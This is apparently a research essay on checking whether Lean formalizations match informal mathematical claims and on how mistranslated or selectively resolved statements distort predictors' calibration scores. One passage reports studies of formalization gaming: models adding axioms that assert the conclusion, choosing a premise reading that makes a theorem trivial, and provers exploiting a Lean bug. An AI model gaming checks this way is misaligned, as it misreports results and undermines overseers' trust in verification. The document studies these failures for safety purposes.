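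The probes missed a real mismatch in one of the paper's examples. The source statement is that a group homomorphism is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. A separate test of the statement's structure flagged this change, but Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a harmless difference in convention. However, the monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (*a*, *b*) to *a* + *b* sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3.

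### Rewording the claim

If a translator gives different results for two wordings of the same claim, at least one of the translations is suspect. *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) tests for this with 60 rules that reword a statement without changing its meaning, such as replacing "if ... then" with "whenever". The paper reports that in all 602 cases where the translations of both wordings compiled, the equivalence check BEq+ proved them equivalent. Rewording mainly affected whether a translation compiled.

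Agreement of this kind shows that a translator is consistent, but a translator that always misreads a term in the same way would also do very well on this check. Only 4.9 to 11.0 percent of the translations of the original wording matched the benchmark's reference. Most of the others did not compile, and some of those that did may still be correct, because BEq+ misses many equivalent pairs.

An example from Feng, Lou and Sharma shows how a disagreement between translations can be more useful than a reference. The exercise is to show that the remainders modulo *n* do not form a group under multiplication when *n* > 1. The translation of the original wording means that no operation makes the remainders a group, which is false because addition does. When "Prove that" is changed to "We show that", the translation means that some remainder has no multiplicative inverse, which is true and captures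 the exercise. Feng, Lou and Sharma count the first translation as correct because it is equivalent to the reference, and the second as too weak. If the equivalence holds, the reference must be false too.

### Matching phrase to phrase

A judge can reach the right overall verdict without finding every error. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called FaithAlign to measure this. Experts linked phrases in 460 informal statements, and in the surrounding text, to the corresponding parts of the Lean versions and marked whether each link was faithful. If a condition was missing from the Lean version, they linked its phrase to nothing. Models then had to produce the same kind of links.

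This format can catch errors that depend on a convention stated elsewhere. In one linear algebra textbook, **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A Lean version of a statement from that book covers only the complex numbers, and a judge who sees the statement without the convention might miss the error.

GPT-6 Astra's links led to the right overall verdict 93.1 percent of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every error in only 34.3 percent of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more errors. For 68.6 percent of the errors that involved the surrounding text, it failed to link the relevant passages at all. Such a model can be a good way to decide whether to reject *F*, but a translator who repairs the errors it found may leave others in place, so it is a poor way to decide that *F* is finished.

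### Expert review

Researchers measure the other checks against labels from human experts. Experts can also recognize when a translation misses the point of a problem, as people did with Erdős problem 728. But they miss errors too, as the audit of Formal Conjectures showed.

Experts often disagree about whether a formal statement says what was meant. When three reviewers independently graded 59 translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9 to 91.1 percent of them. In a separate set of translations, an AI review with access to Lean found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed, both confirmed in Lean. One translation had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement was false.

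Reviewers can also overestimate the importance of a difference. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space *V*. It asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the map's null space and that the map still sends onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the hypothesis that *V* is finite-dimensional, which they say the result needs. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice implies that every subspace has a complement, so the Lean version is a true generalization of the exercise.

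The other checks can therefore make an expert more effective. For example, an expert can more easily judge whether a missing hypothesis matters after a prover has tried to find a counterexample.

### What selection does

A check's accuracy depends on how people choose the statements it is applied to. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 translations of claims, of which 800 are faithful, 100 contain errors that the check can detect, and 100 contain errors that it cannot. Someone discards the translations that fail the check, then keeps only those that a prover can prove.

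| | Generated | Pass the check | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| Detectable error | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetectable error | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Share unfaithful | 20% | 11% | 43% |

The prover succeeds on 10 percent of the faithful translations and 60 percent of those with undetectable errors, because many of the flawed translations are vacuous or too weak. The check cuts the error rate almost in half, but keeping only the translations the prover can prove then raises it to 43 percent. The check cannot detect any of the remaining errors, so running it again would not help.

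Retrying until a translation passes can have a similar effect. If a claim is too difficult for the system to translate faithfully, only attempts with undetectable errors can pass. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9 percent of translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5 percent from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements need more steps anyway, so retrying may not have caused all of this decline, but a long run is still a useful warning sign.

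Selection can also improve translations. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 50 versions of each ProofNet statement, discarded those that did not compile, and chose among the rest by how well they agreed with one another. This raised accuracy from 31.0 to 45.1 percent. Selecting by agreement does not favor easy statements, as selecting for provability does, but if most versions share a misreading, it will favor the misreading.

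A system that writes both the statement and the proof might exploit this freedom. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, use "formalization gaming" for errors, intentional or not, that allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming when the models wrote everything in one pass. Even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

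The results changed when the models had to finalize the translation before starting the proof. In 107 cases across 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom at the proof stage. More than half of the added axioms that Kim and colleagues classified simply stated the conclusion. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the finalized translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which no such comparison can reveal. In one problem, it wrote that a certain reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial" and then used that reading.

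Both models are more than a year old and the problems were short, so the rates may not apply to current systems, though the difference in how easy the errors are to detect probably still applies.

Faulty statements can also distort measurements of how good provers are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their tools on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The tools produced 4,833 findings, and 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. Neither number gives an error rate, because some benchmarks overlap and many of the unproven findings may be false alarms. Correcting some of the statements showed that the defects had raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

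They also expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any verification loophole that increases their reward. At least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers relied on a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success without a normal kernel check. If developers reward a translator for producing statements that a prover can prove, training may similarly favor undetectable errors.

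### Fixing the statement in advance

One remedy is for someone else to write *F* before the system being tested sees the question. The system's developers then cannot choose the version that suits them, and other people have time to find mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this has worked for some major results. After informal announcements of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, formal proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed both.

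A more complicated case is OpenAI's announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling whether the equations' solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. The official problem description lists four alternative statements, and proving any one of them would earn the prize. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no external force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, solutions can break down for some smooth initial flow and some smooth external force.

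OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the repository's own Lean statement, with changes only to imports, labels, namespace and notation. This largely removes the worry that OpenAI chose a convenient formalization. Before the institute awards the prize, its rules still require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

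Whether people meant the forced version depends on who is asking. The official description explicitly allows a force in C and D, so a formal statement with a force is faithful to it in this respect. But someone may want to know whether a fluid left to itself can break down. C and D do not answer that question, because A and B could both be true even if C and D are. Suppose a predictor gave a credence of 0.2 to "solutions can break down", on the understanding that no force acts on the fluid. If the outcome came from C, the predictor would receive a penalty of 0.64, even if 0.2 was a sensible credence for the unforced question.

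Even when statements are fixed in advance, provers are more likely to settle the conjectures that a mistake in the formal statement has made easy, so the maintainers inspect any result for an open conjecture by hand. A public collection of formal statements about alignment schemes would need the same inspection. It would also help if the people who wrote the statements did not train the predictor.

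### Intentions that nobody has written down

Every check in this section compares one text with another, such as a back-translation, a second formalization, a test lemma or a textbook convention, so none can compare a text with an intention that nobody has written down.

Feng, Mao and colleagues measured how well models notice missing context. They removed the informal context from 146 pairs of statements, which left 85 pairs where the remaining text was not enough to determine whether the translation was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2 percent of these as undecidable. For 52 of the 85 pairs, it correctly judged both a faithful and an unfaithful version when the context spelled out the intended reading, but gave a definite verdict every time without that context.

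A textbook had the missing information for those pairs. There may be no such text for the claim "a machine unsure of our preferences will let us switch it off". If a translator assumes that the human never errs, a judge could find nothing in the English sentence that contradicts this assumption.

The best way to learn more is to ask the person who made the claim. The probes from fingerprinting could serve as questions, such as whether the claim should still hold if the human errs one time in five. The answer would be a new text to check *F* against. But somebody has to think of the question, and if the person had never considered human error, they would be deciding what to claim as they answered.

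## What mistranslated statements do to a calibration score

Any large collection of formal statements will contain some unfaithful ones, because every check misses a few. How these affect a predictor's record depends on whether the predictor judges the informal claim *I* or the formal statement *F*, and on which statements people manage to resolve. A calibration record for mathematical statements can mislead even when every translation is faithful.

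### Calibration when the truth is already fixed

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved that algorithms called logical inductors are calibrated in a precise sense, even though no chance process decides whether a formal statement is true. A logical inductor gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities daily, while a slower process produces proofs. A share in a sentence costs its current probability in dollars and pays one dollar if the sentence is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time makes unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount.

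Calibration follows from this. Suppose one sentence comes up each day, and the inductor prices infinitely many of them at about 80 cents. If only 60 percent of those were true, a trader who sold a share in each would take in about 80 cents per share and pay out 60 on average, so the profits would grow without limit. The proportion of true sentences among them must therefore approach 80 percent, if it converges at all. This holds for sequences that a computer can write down quickly, and only if the axioms decide every sentence in them.

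Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the proviso with a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and so on. All the sentences in a cluster have the same truth value, which depends on whether some very remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot compute those digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. But when a cluster ends, it makes up about 90 percent of the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is either above 0.9 or below 0.1, and it never settles down. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated on most days, even though their probabilities are right.

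The Brier score in this example stays at 0.25, because a credence of 0.5 gets the same penalty whether the sentence is true or false. Only its two parts, the calibration score and the refinement score, change. When 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, the calibration score is 0.16 and the refinement score is 0.09.

Formal statements about alignment would probably come in clusters too, because many would share definitions. If 200 statements begin with "all honest debaters" and no debater satisfies the definition of honesty, all 200 are vacuously true, and their outcomes are closer to one observation than to 200.

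A logical inductor does better when it gets timely feedback. If a fast program can determine whether each sentence is true before the next one comes up, the average gap between probabilities and outcomes shrinks to zero, even if the share of true sentences never converges. A record of open problems provides little such feedback, since many of the problems may stay open for years.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80 percent forecasts come true less than 80 percent of the time can raise that rate by also assigning 80 percent to statements it knows are true. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger property, roughly that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence on which the inductor has a predictable bias. A proper score such as the Brier score discourages this kind of faking, because it gives a penalty of 0.04 each time the reasoner reports 0.8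 for a statement it knows is true.

All of these results hold in the limit, possibly after a very long time, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Nobody has shown that a trained predictor has the same properties. The theorems also don't depend on what a sentence was supposed to mean, so a logical inductor would be calibrated on mistranslated statements too.

### When the translation decides the outcome

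Suppose now that the predictor reads only the informal claim *I*, and the formal statement *F* decides the outcome. Two error rates describe the damage:

- *e*₁ is the probability that *F* is false when *I* is true.
- *e*₀ is the probability that *F* is true when *I* is false.

If *I* is true with probability *p*, the outcome is 1 with probability

$$P(F) = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_0,$$

and the mismatch probability is *pe*₁ + (1 − *p*)*e*₀. A predictor that is perfectly calibrated on informal claims would see the following frequencies in its record.

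| Credence in *I* | *e*₁ = *e*₀ = 0.1 | *e*₁ = 0.2, *e*₀ = 0 | *e*₁ = 0, *e*₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

With equal error rates, the frequencies move toward 0.5, as they also would for an overconfident predictor, and the record alone can't distinguish the two cases. In the last column, where errors only turn false statements into true ones, the predictor seems too pessimistic, especially about claims to which it assigns low probability. This is the worrying case for safety, because a predictor that learned from such a record would raise its credence in a false claim about an alignment scheme from 0.05 to 0.24.

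The errors can also reverse the ranking of two predictors. If claims are true with probability 0.95 and the error rates are 0.1, a predictor that answers 0.95 has an expected penalty of 0.1285, while one that answers 0.86 has 0.1204 and so scores better. With correct outcomes, the penalties would be 0.0475 and 0.0556, and the first predictor would score better.

### Correcting for known error rates

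Anyone who knows *e*₁ and *e*₀ can in principle remove the bias. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) does this for forecasts whose true outcome nobody observes, using a proxy outcome that is sometimes wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) is the journal version.

The idea is to choose two new penalties, *φ*₁ for when the proxy is 1 and *φ*₀ for when it is 0, so that their average equals the penalty the forecaster deserves. Let *S*₁ be the ordinary penalty if the claim is true and *S*₀ the penalty if it is false. For the Brier score and a credence of *q*, these are (1 − *q*)² and *q*². If the claim is true, the proxy is 1 with probability 1 − *e*₁, and if it is false, the proxy is 1 with probability *e*₀. The new penalties must therefore satisfy

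$$(1-e_1)\varphi_1 + e_1\varphi_0 = S_1, \qquad e_0\varphi_1 + (1-e_0)\varphi_0 = S_0.$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{(1-e_0)S_1 - e_1 S_0}{1-e_1-e_0}, \qquad \varphi_0 = \frac{(1-e_1)S_0 - e_0 S_1}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

For a credence of 0.95 and error rates of 0.1, *φ*₁ is −0.11 and *φ*₀ is 1.015. Single penalties can thus be negative or greater than 1, but their average is correct. If the claims are true 95 percent of the time, then in 86 percent of cases the proxy is 1, and the average penalty is 0.86 × (−0.11) + 0.14 × 1.015 = 0.0475. This is the average penalty the predictor would have received on correct outcomes, and the predictor that answers 0.95 again beats the one that answers 0.86.

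The correction makes the score noisier. It divides the gap between the two possible penalties by 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀, which widens the gap by a quarter in this example. If both error rates were 0.4, the correction would make the gap five times as wide, and an equally precise average would need about 25 times as many statements. If the two rates add up to 1, *F* carries no information about *I*, and no correction exists.

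### Why the correction fails for translations

The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same whatever credence the predictor gives, meaning that the proxy is independent of the forecast once the truth of the claim is fixed. Liu and Chen make this assumption explicitly for forecasters' reports and also assume that each forecaster's error rates are the same for every task. There are two good reasons to doubt the independence assumption for translations.

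One reason is that translators are more likely to get vague claims wrong, and sensible predictors are less sure about them. Suppose half the claims in a record are clear, with error rates of 0 and a well-founded credence of 0.95. The other half are vague, with error rates of 0.2 and a well-founded credence of 0.6. Each error rate then averages 0.1 across the record, and someone who applies the correction with those averages gets the following.

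| Claims | Penalty on true outcomes | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.048 | 0.048 | −0.054 |
| Vague | 0.240 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.096 |

The correction increases the score's error from 0.004 to 0.048, in the predictor's favor. A negative average for the clear claims is a warning, because an average of squares can't be negative, but someone who looked only at the overall figure of 0.096 would see nothing wrong. Separate error rates for clear and vague claims would solve this problem, if somebody could sort the claims reliably.

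The other reason is that the predictor and the translator may be similar language models that misread the same phrases. In an extreme case, both misread the same tenth of the claims, and the predictor gives every claim a credence of 0 or 1. Its credences match *F* perfectly, for a Brier score of 0, but its true score on the informal claims is 0.1. The correction moves the score the wrong way, to −0.125, because it allows for translation errors that did not worsen the predictor's score.

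The error rates are also hard to obtain. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies surrogate scoring to forecasts about scientific claims, describes finding a proxy with known error rates as the remaining challenge. It estimates both from the predictions of all participants across many questions. One such method, by Liu and Chen, uses how often pairs and triples of forecasters agree, and requires knowing only whether more than half of the claims are true. On data from human forecasters, the resulting scores came close to the true Brier scores.

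One could try the same with several translations of each claim by different systems. But if the systems share their errors, their formal statements will always have the same truth value, and the estimated error rate will be zero. Auditing translations of claims whose truth people already know would give better estimates. Those claims would mostly be established results with careful wording, though, and may be mistranslated far less often than the claims people want to ask about.

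### When the predictor judges the formal statement

A predictor that reads the formal statement *F* itself avoids these problems, but its score then measures its calibration on *F*. How much we can infer from that score about the informal claim *I* depends partly on which formal statements end up in the record.

The record contains only resolved statements, and flawed statements are often easier to resolve. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 statements are flawed, and provers resolve 40 percent of the flawed ones but 5 percent of the sound ones. They resolve 40 flawed and 45 sound statements, so flawed statements make up 47 percent of the record. The eightfold difference in resolution rates raises the ratio of flawed to sound statements from 1 to 9 in the collection to 8 to 9 in the record.

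The effect is stronger when provers resolve few of the sound statements. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI system AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems in Lean, or 2.5 percent, and 44 of 492 conjectures from the integer sequence encyclopedia, or 9 percent. If provers resolved only 2.5 percent of the sound statements in the example, flawed ones would make up 64 percent of the record. This need not happen in every subject. A human reviewer found no misformalization among 44 resolved conjectures from that encyclopedia, where the definitions are elementary.

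Mistranslated statements can improve or worsen a predictor's score. A predictor that parses Lean carefully may detect that a statement is vacuous and give it a credence of 0.99. Suppose its Brier score is 0.02 on the 40 flawed statements and 0.24 on the 45 sound ones, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Its overall score is 0.14, which looks respectable only because it detected the flaws. Another predictor might match *F* to the famous conjecture it resembles and answer as if *F* were faithful. The flawed statements would worsen its score even if its predictions about the real conjectures were excellent.

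Selection can distort a calibration record even when no statement is flawed, because proofs and disproofs are not equally easy to find. Refuting a conjecture may take one counterexample, while proving it may take a new theory. Suppose a predictor gives a credence of 0.5 to each of 1,000 statements, exactly half of which are true. If provers resolve 4 percent of the true statements and 12 percent of the false ones, the record has 20 true statements and 60 false ones. Only 25 percent of the resolved statements are true, so the predictor will seem badly overconfident even though it was perfectly calibrated on the whole set.

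### A study of 100 conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, provide a rare set of numerical forecasts about open problems and describe what went wrong with the problem statements. On August 12, 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures, half obscure and half moderately well known, in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to consider its chance of resolving each one at least 50 percent. It then estimated its probability of resolving each one, between 0.50 and 0.99. The same family of models worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy had to approve each solution.

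The model forecast its own success at finding a complete proof or a counterexample, which is different from a credence in the conjecture. A mathematician can be 95 percent sure that a conjecture is true and give herself a 1 percent chance of proving it. The study therefore cannot show whether the model's credences in mathematical statements are calibrated, but it does show how a list of informal conjectures becomes a list of outcomes.

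Eight of the 100 problems had already been solved, two by the model while it prepared the list and six in published work. The model answered 11 of the remaining 92. Two of those answers depended on conditions being missing from the problem statements, so Khaitan and colleagues removed both problems. They removed three more because the entries did not state a clear true-or-false question. The model had solved 9 of the 87 problems that were left.

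| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The mean forecast was 0.617, or about 54 expected solutions, but the success rate was 0.103. The Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and a constant forecast of 0.1 about 0.09. Part of the overconfidence comes from the design, which ruled out forecasts below 0.5. The request for 100 problems above 0.5 may also have encouraged the model to inflate its estimates to fill the list.

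The forecasts seemed to rank the problems better than chance. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 0.5. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 87 problems suggests, because some of the solutions were related. Two of the nine came from one argument about magnetic fields and three from another about singularities, so the nine amount to about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together in their analysis, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91. They also did not control how much effort the model spent on each problem, and more effort on the promising ones would have helped the forecasts come true.

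### The two wrong questions

Both of the removed answers were correct for the question as written. In one problem, L2, the claim was that every solution of a certain kind to an equation with a parameter *a* is a quadratic function unless *a* lies between −2/3 and −1/3. The equation constrains the rate of change of a quantity raised to the power *a*. At *a* = 0 that power is 1 everywhere and its rate of change is 0, so the equation holds for every function. The model's counterexample was ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *x*⁴, which is a solution only for this trivial reason.

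The other, L30, concerned generalized surfaces built from weighted sheets. The claim was that if such a surface is balanced as soap films are and touches a smooth surface of the same type closely enough at a point, it must lie inside the smooth surface near that point. The model's counterexample stacked infinitely many planes ever closer to a base plane, with weights *e*⁻⁴, *e*⁻¹⁶, *e*⁻⁶⁴ and so on. These weights shrink so quickly that the contact is as close as the claim requires, but the extra planes never lie inside the base plane. In the intended conjecture all weights are whole numbers, which cannot shrink like this.

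Khaitan and colleagues report the scores at each stage of the exclusions. The table also gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and success rate across the five bands.

| Problems included | Number | Solved | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 100 | 13 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecast | 92 | 11 | 0.347 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
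| The same, with L2 and L30 counted as failures | 92 | 9 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| Without the five flawed entries | 87 | 9 | 0.351 | 0.513 | 0.714 |

The Brier score hardly changed. Switching an outcome from 1 to 0 adds 2*p* − 1 to the penalty for a forecast of *p*, so the penalty rose by 0.30 for L2, where the forecast was 0.65, and stayed the same for L30, where it was 0.50. Averaged over 92 problems, this raises the score by 0.003. The AUROC rose more, from 0.660 to 0.718, because the model's forecasts for these two problems were not especially high.

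Flawed statements can distort a calibration score, though they mattered little here because the model's overconfidence was so much larger. For a good predictor that gave 0.95 to both, the change would have added about 0.02 to the Brier score, which could be most of its total.

The two answers also suggest how strong selection by resolution can be. Only 5 of the 92 entries (5 percent) were flawed, but they supplied 2 of the 11 answers (18 percent). The model answered 40 percent of the flawed entries and 10 percent of the others. These counts are very small, and the difference is probably exaggerated because a flaw is more likely to be noticed once a problem has been solved.

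The flawed answers would have counted for more if the forecasts had been credences in each conjecture's truth. Khaitan and colleagues could count every unsolved problem as a failure, so all 87 problems entered the score. A credence in a conjecture's truth can't be scored until someone settles the conjecture. Only 14 of the 92 problems would have qualified, 11 answered by the model and three solved by other people after the forecast. Two of those 14 outcomes would have been for the wrong question.

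### The transcription gap

All nine solutions have proofs in Lean, but Khaitan and colleagues warn of a "transcription gap". Mathlib lacks much of geometric analysis, including the weighted surfaces of L30 and the theory of how surfaces move under their own curvature. Where a conjecture needs such material, the Lean file takes the missing facts as named hypotheses and proves the rest from them. For the problems about magnetic fields, for example, the Lean files assume a lemma that certain sequences of functions have a limit.

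The abstract mentions such assumptions for a couple of questions, but the appendix lists them for eight of the nine solutions. An outcome of 1 for these problems therefore depends on a conditional theorem and on a judgment that its hypotheses are true. That judgment may well be right, since several of the hypotheses are standard results, but Lean's kernel has not checked it. The files that need essentially no such assumptions are the four explicit counterexamples, none of which is among the nine. Two of these counterexamples answered problems that were already solved, and the other two are for L2 and L30.

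Back-translation did not catch the missing conditions in L2 and L30 either, and all 13 files passed. The check had found errors in an earlier draft, including a missing change of scale. But the conditions in L2 and L30 were probably lost when the conjectures were added to the list, before anyone wrote any Lean, and the Lean versions matched the list.

### Right answers to the wrong Erdős problems

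Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a much larger study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website then listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded those answers. They could not give a definite verdict on 12, and they graded the other 200 as follows.

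| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79 percent) addressed the wrong question. A forecaster who gave each answer a 30 percent chance of being right would look well calibrated if answers were scored on technical correctness, but too optimistic by a factor of almost five if they were scored on the intended question. Only four of the other 13 answers appeared to be new, and the rest had solutions in the literature.

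Most of the 50 came from conventions that the website explains but that Aletheia was not given. For example, "complete" has a strong and a weak sense for sets of numbers, and the agent often picked the wrong one. In other cases, the website or Erdős's own writings omitted a condition. The share of wrong readings would presumably have been lower if Aletheia had been given the conventions, so 79 percent is not an estimate for a carefully prepared list. The figure does support the worry about selection. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 700 problems the agent misread, but if it misread fewer than 79 percent, it answered a larger share of the misread problems correctly than of the others. If it misread 140, for instance, it answered 36 percent of those correctly and about 2 percent of the rest.

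Many of the misread problems were trivial, which helped expose them. The error in Erdős problem 75 was harder to catch. The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colors if connected points must have different colors, but in which every finite part contains a large set of points with no connections among them. Aletheia correctly solved the version on the website using a published theorem, and that version was not trivial. The website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper by leaving out a limit on the number of points in the graph. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

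A predictor could have given this faulty version a sensible credence, and a prover could have settled it, without any surprising result to make someone recheck the statement. Feng and colleagues say that checking whether answers addressed the intended problem and were new took them longer than any other step, and that formal verification cannot help with it.

### Taking flawed statements out of the record

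The natural remedy is to audit the resolved statements and drop the flawed ones, as Khaitan and colleagues did. In the example with 1,000 statements, this would leave only 45 sound ones. If the predictor had given all 45 a credence of 0.8, the share that turned out true would have a standard error of 0.06, so it would be hard to distinguish a calibrated predictor from one whose 0.8 forecasts come true 70 percent of the time. If the statements share definitions, the uncertainty is larger still.

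The choice of which statements to audit also affects the score, because people tend to recheck results that contradict the predictor and not those that agree with it. Suppose 100 statements are vacuously true, but the predictor fails to detect this and assigns a credence of 0.1 to half of them and 0.9 to the other half. Its Brier score on the 100 is 0.41. If the auditors examine only the surprising outcomes, they will find the flaw in the first 50 and remove them. The score on the remaining 50 is 0.01, which makes the predictor appear almost perfect on statements it misinterpreted.

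Auditing the whole collection before anyone tries to resolve the statements avoids this bias. If that is too much work, auditors can take random samples of the resolved and the unresolved statements and judge them without seeing the credences or outcomes. Comparing the two samples would also show how much more often flawed statements get resolved than sound ones. The two studies give only a rough idea of this number, since the misread Erdős problems and two of the five flawed entries in geometric analysis were found through answers.

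## What calibration on formal statements licenses about the informal claim

Suppose auditors have removed the flawed statements without bias, provers have settled enough of the rest, and the predictor has turned out well calibrated on formal statements. It assigns a credence of 0.99 to *F*, a translation of the claim *I* that debate keeps a system honest. The person who asked still needs to know how confident to be in *I*.

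### The mismatch bound

*I* can be true together with *F* or without it, and *F* can be true together with *I* or without it, so

$$P(I) = P(I \text{ and } F) + P(I \text{ and not } F),$$
$$P(F) = P(I \text{ and } F) + P(F \text{ and not } I).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$P(I) - P(F) = P(I \text{ and not } F) - P(F \text{ and not } I).$$

The terms on the right are the probabilities of the two kinds of mismatch. Neither is negative, and they add up to the mismatch probability, so their difference cannot be larger than that in either direction:

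$$|P(I) - P(F)| \le P(I \text{ and } F \text{ differ in truth value}).$$

If *P*(*F*) is 0.99 and the mismatch probability is 0.05, then *P*(*I*) is between 0.94 and 0.96, a narrower range than the 0.94 to 1 that the bound alone allows. *F* is false with probability 0.01, so at most 0.01 of the mismatch probability can come from cases in which *I* is true and *F* is false. The other 0.04 or more must come from cases in which *F* is true and *I* is false. When a predictor is nearly certain of *F*, most of the possible mismatches are therefore cases in which the informal claim is false.

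The mismatch probability is usually smaller than the probability that *F* is unfaithful, because an unfaithful *F* can still share *I*'s truth value. If one translation in ten had nothing to do with its claim, and half of those claims were true, *F* and *I* would differ in 5 percent of cases and agree by chance in another 5 percent.

The probabilities in the bound must all be conditioned on the same information. The mismatch rate across all translations can be far lower than the rate among statements the predictor is nearly certain of, because vacuous statements are easy to be certain of. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are vacuous versions of false claims, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to these and to 150 others. The vacuous translations are then 5 percent of the collection but 25 percent of the statements assigned 0.99.

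Some decisions require more certainty than a mismatch probability of 0.05 allows. If a developer will deploy a system only when the risk that *I* is false is at most one in a thousand, that probability is fifty times too high, even if someone proves *F*. A better predictor would hardly help. To show by audit that the mismatch probability is below 0.001, with 95 percent confidence, experts would have to check about 3,000 comparable translations and find no mismatch. Their own error rate would also have to be below 0.001, which is unlikely, since expert reviewers often disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Intensive work on a single statement might get its mismatch probability well below the average, but it would be hard to show that the probability was as low as one in a thousand.

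### Bracketing the claim

A translator who cannot be sure that *F* matches *I* can choose to make *F* stronger or weaker than *I*. If *F* implies *I*, then *P*(*I*) ≥ *P*(*F*), and if *I* implies *F*, then *P*(*I*) ≤ *P*(*F*). An *F* strong enough to imply *I* can therefore support *I* even if the two often differ in truth value. With such an *F*, if *P*(*F*) is 0.7 and *P*(*I*) is 0.95, they differ with probability 0.25, but only in cases where *I* is true and *F* is false. If *F* might not imply *I*, the lower bound on *P*(*I*) falls only by the probability that *F* is true and *I* is false.

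A real predictor may violate these inequalities. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the reason with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody with limited computing time can reason like that. A predictor may likewise give *I* a lower credence than *F* until it recognizes that *F* implies *I*. Lean cannot prove this implication, because *I* has no Lean version, so somebody has to argue for it in words.

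A strong statement and a weak one together set limits on both sides. An example is the claim that both debaters are honest when each plays a best response to the other.

- **Sufficient statement, *S*.** Under best responses, neither debater says anything false or leaves out anything relevant.
- **Necessary statement, *N*.** Under best responses, neither debater says anything false.

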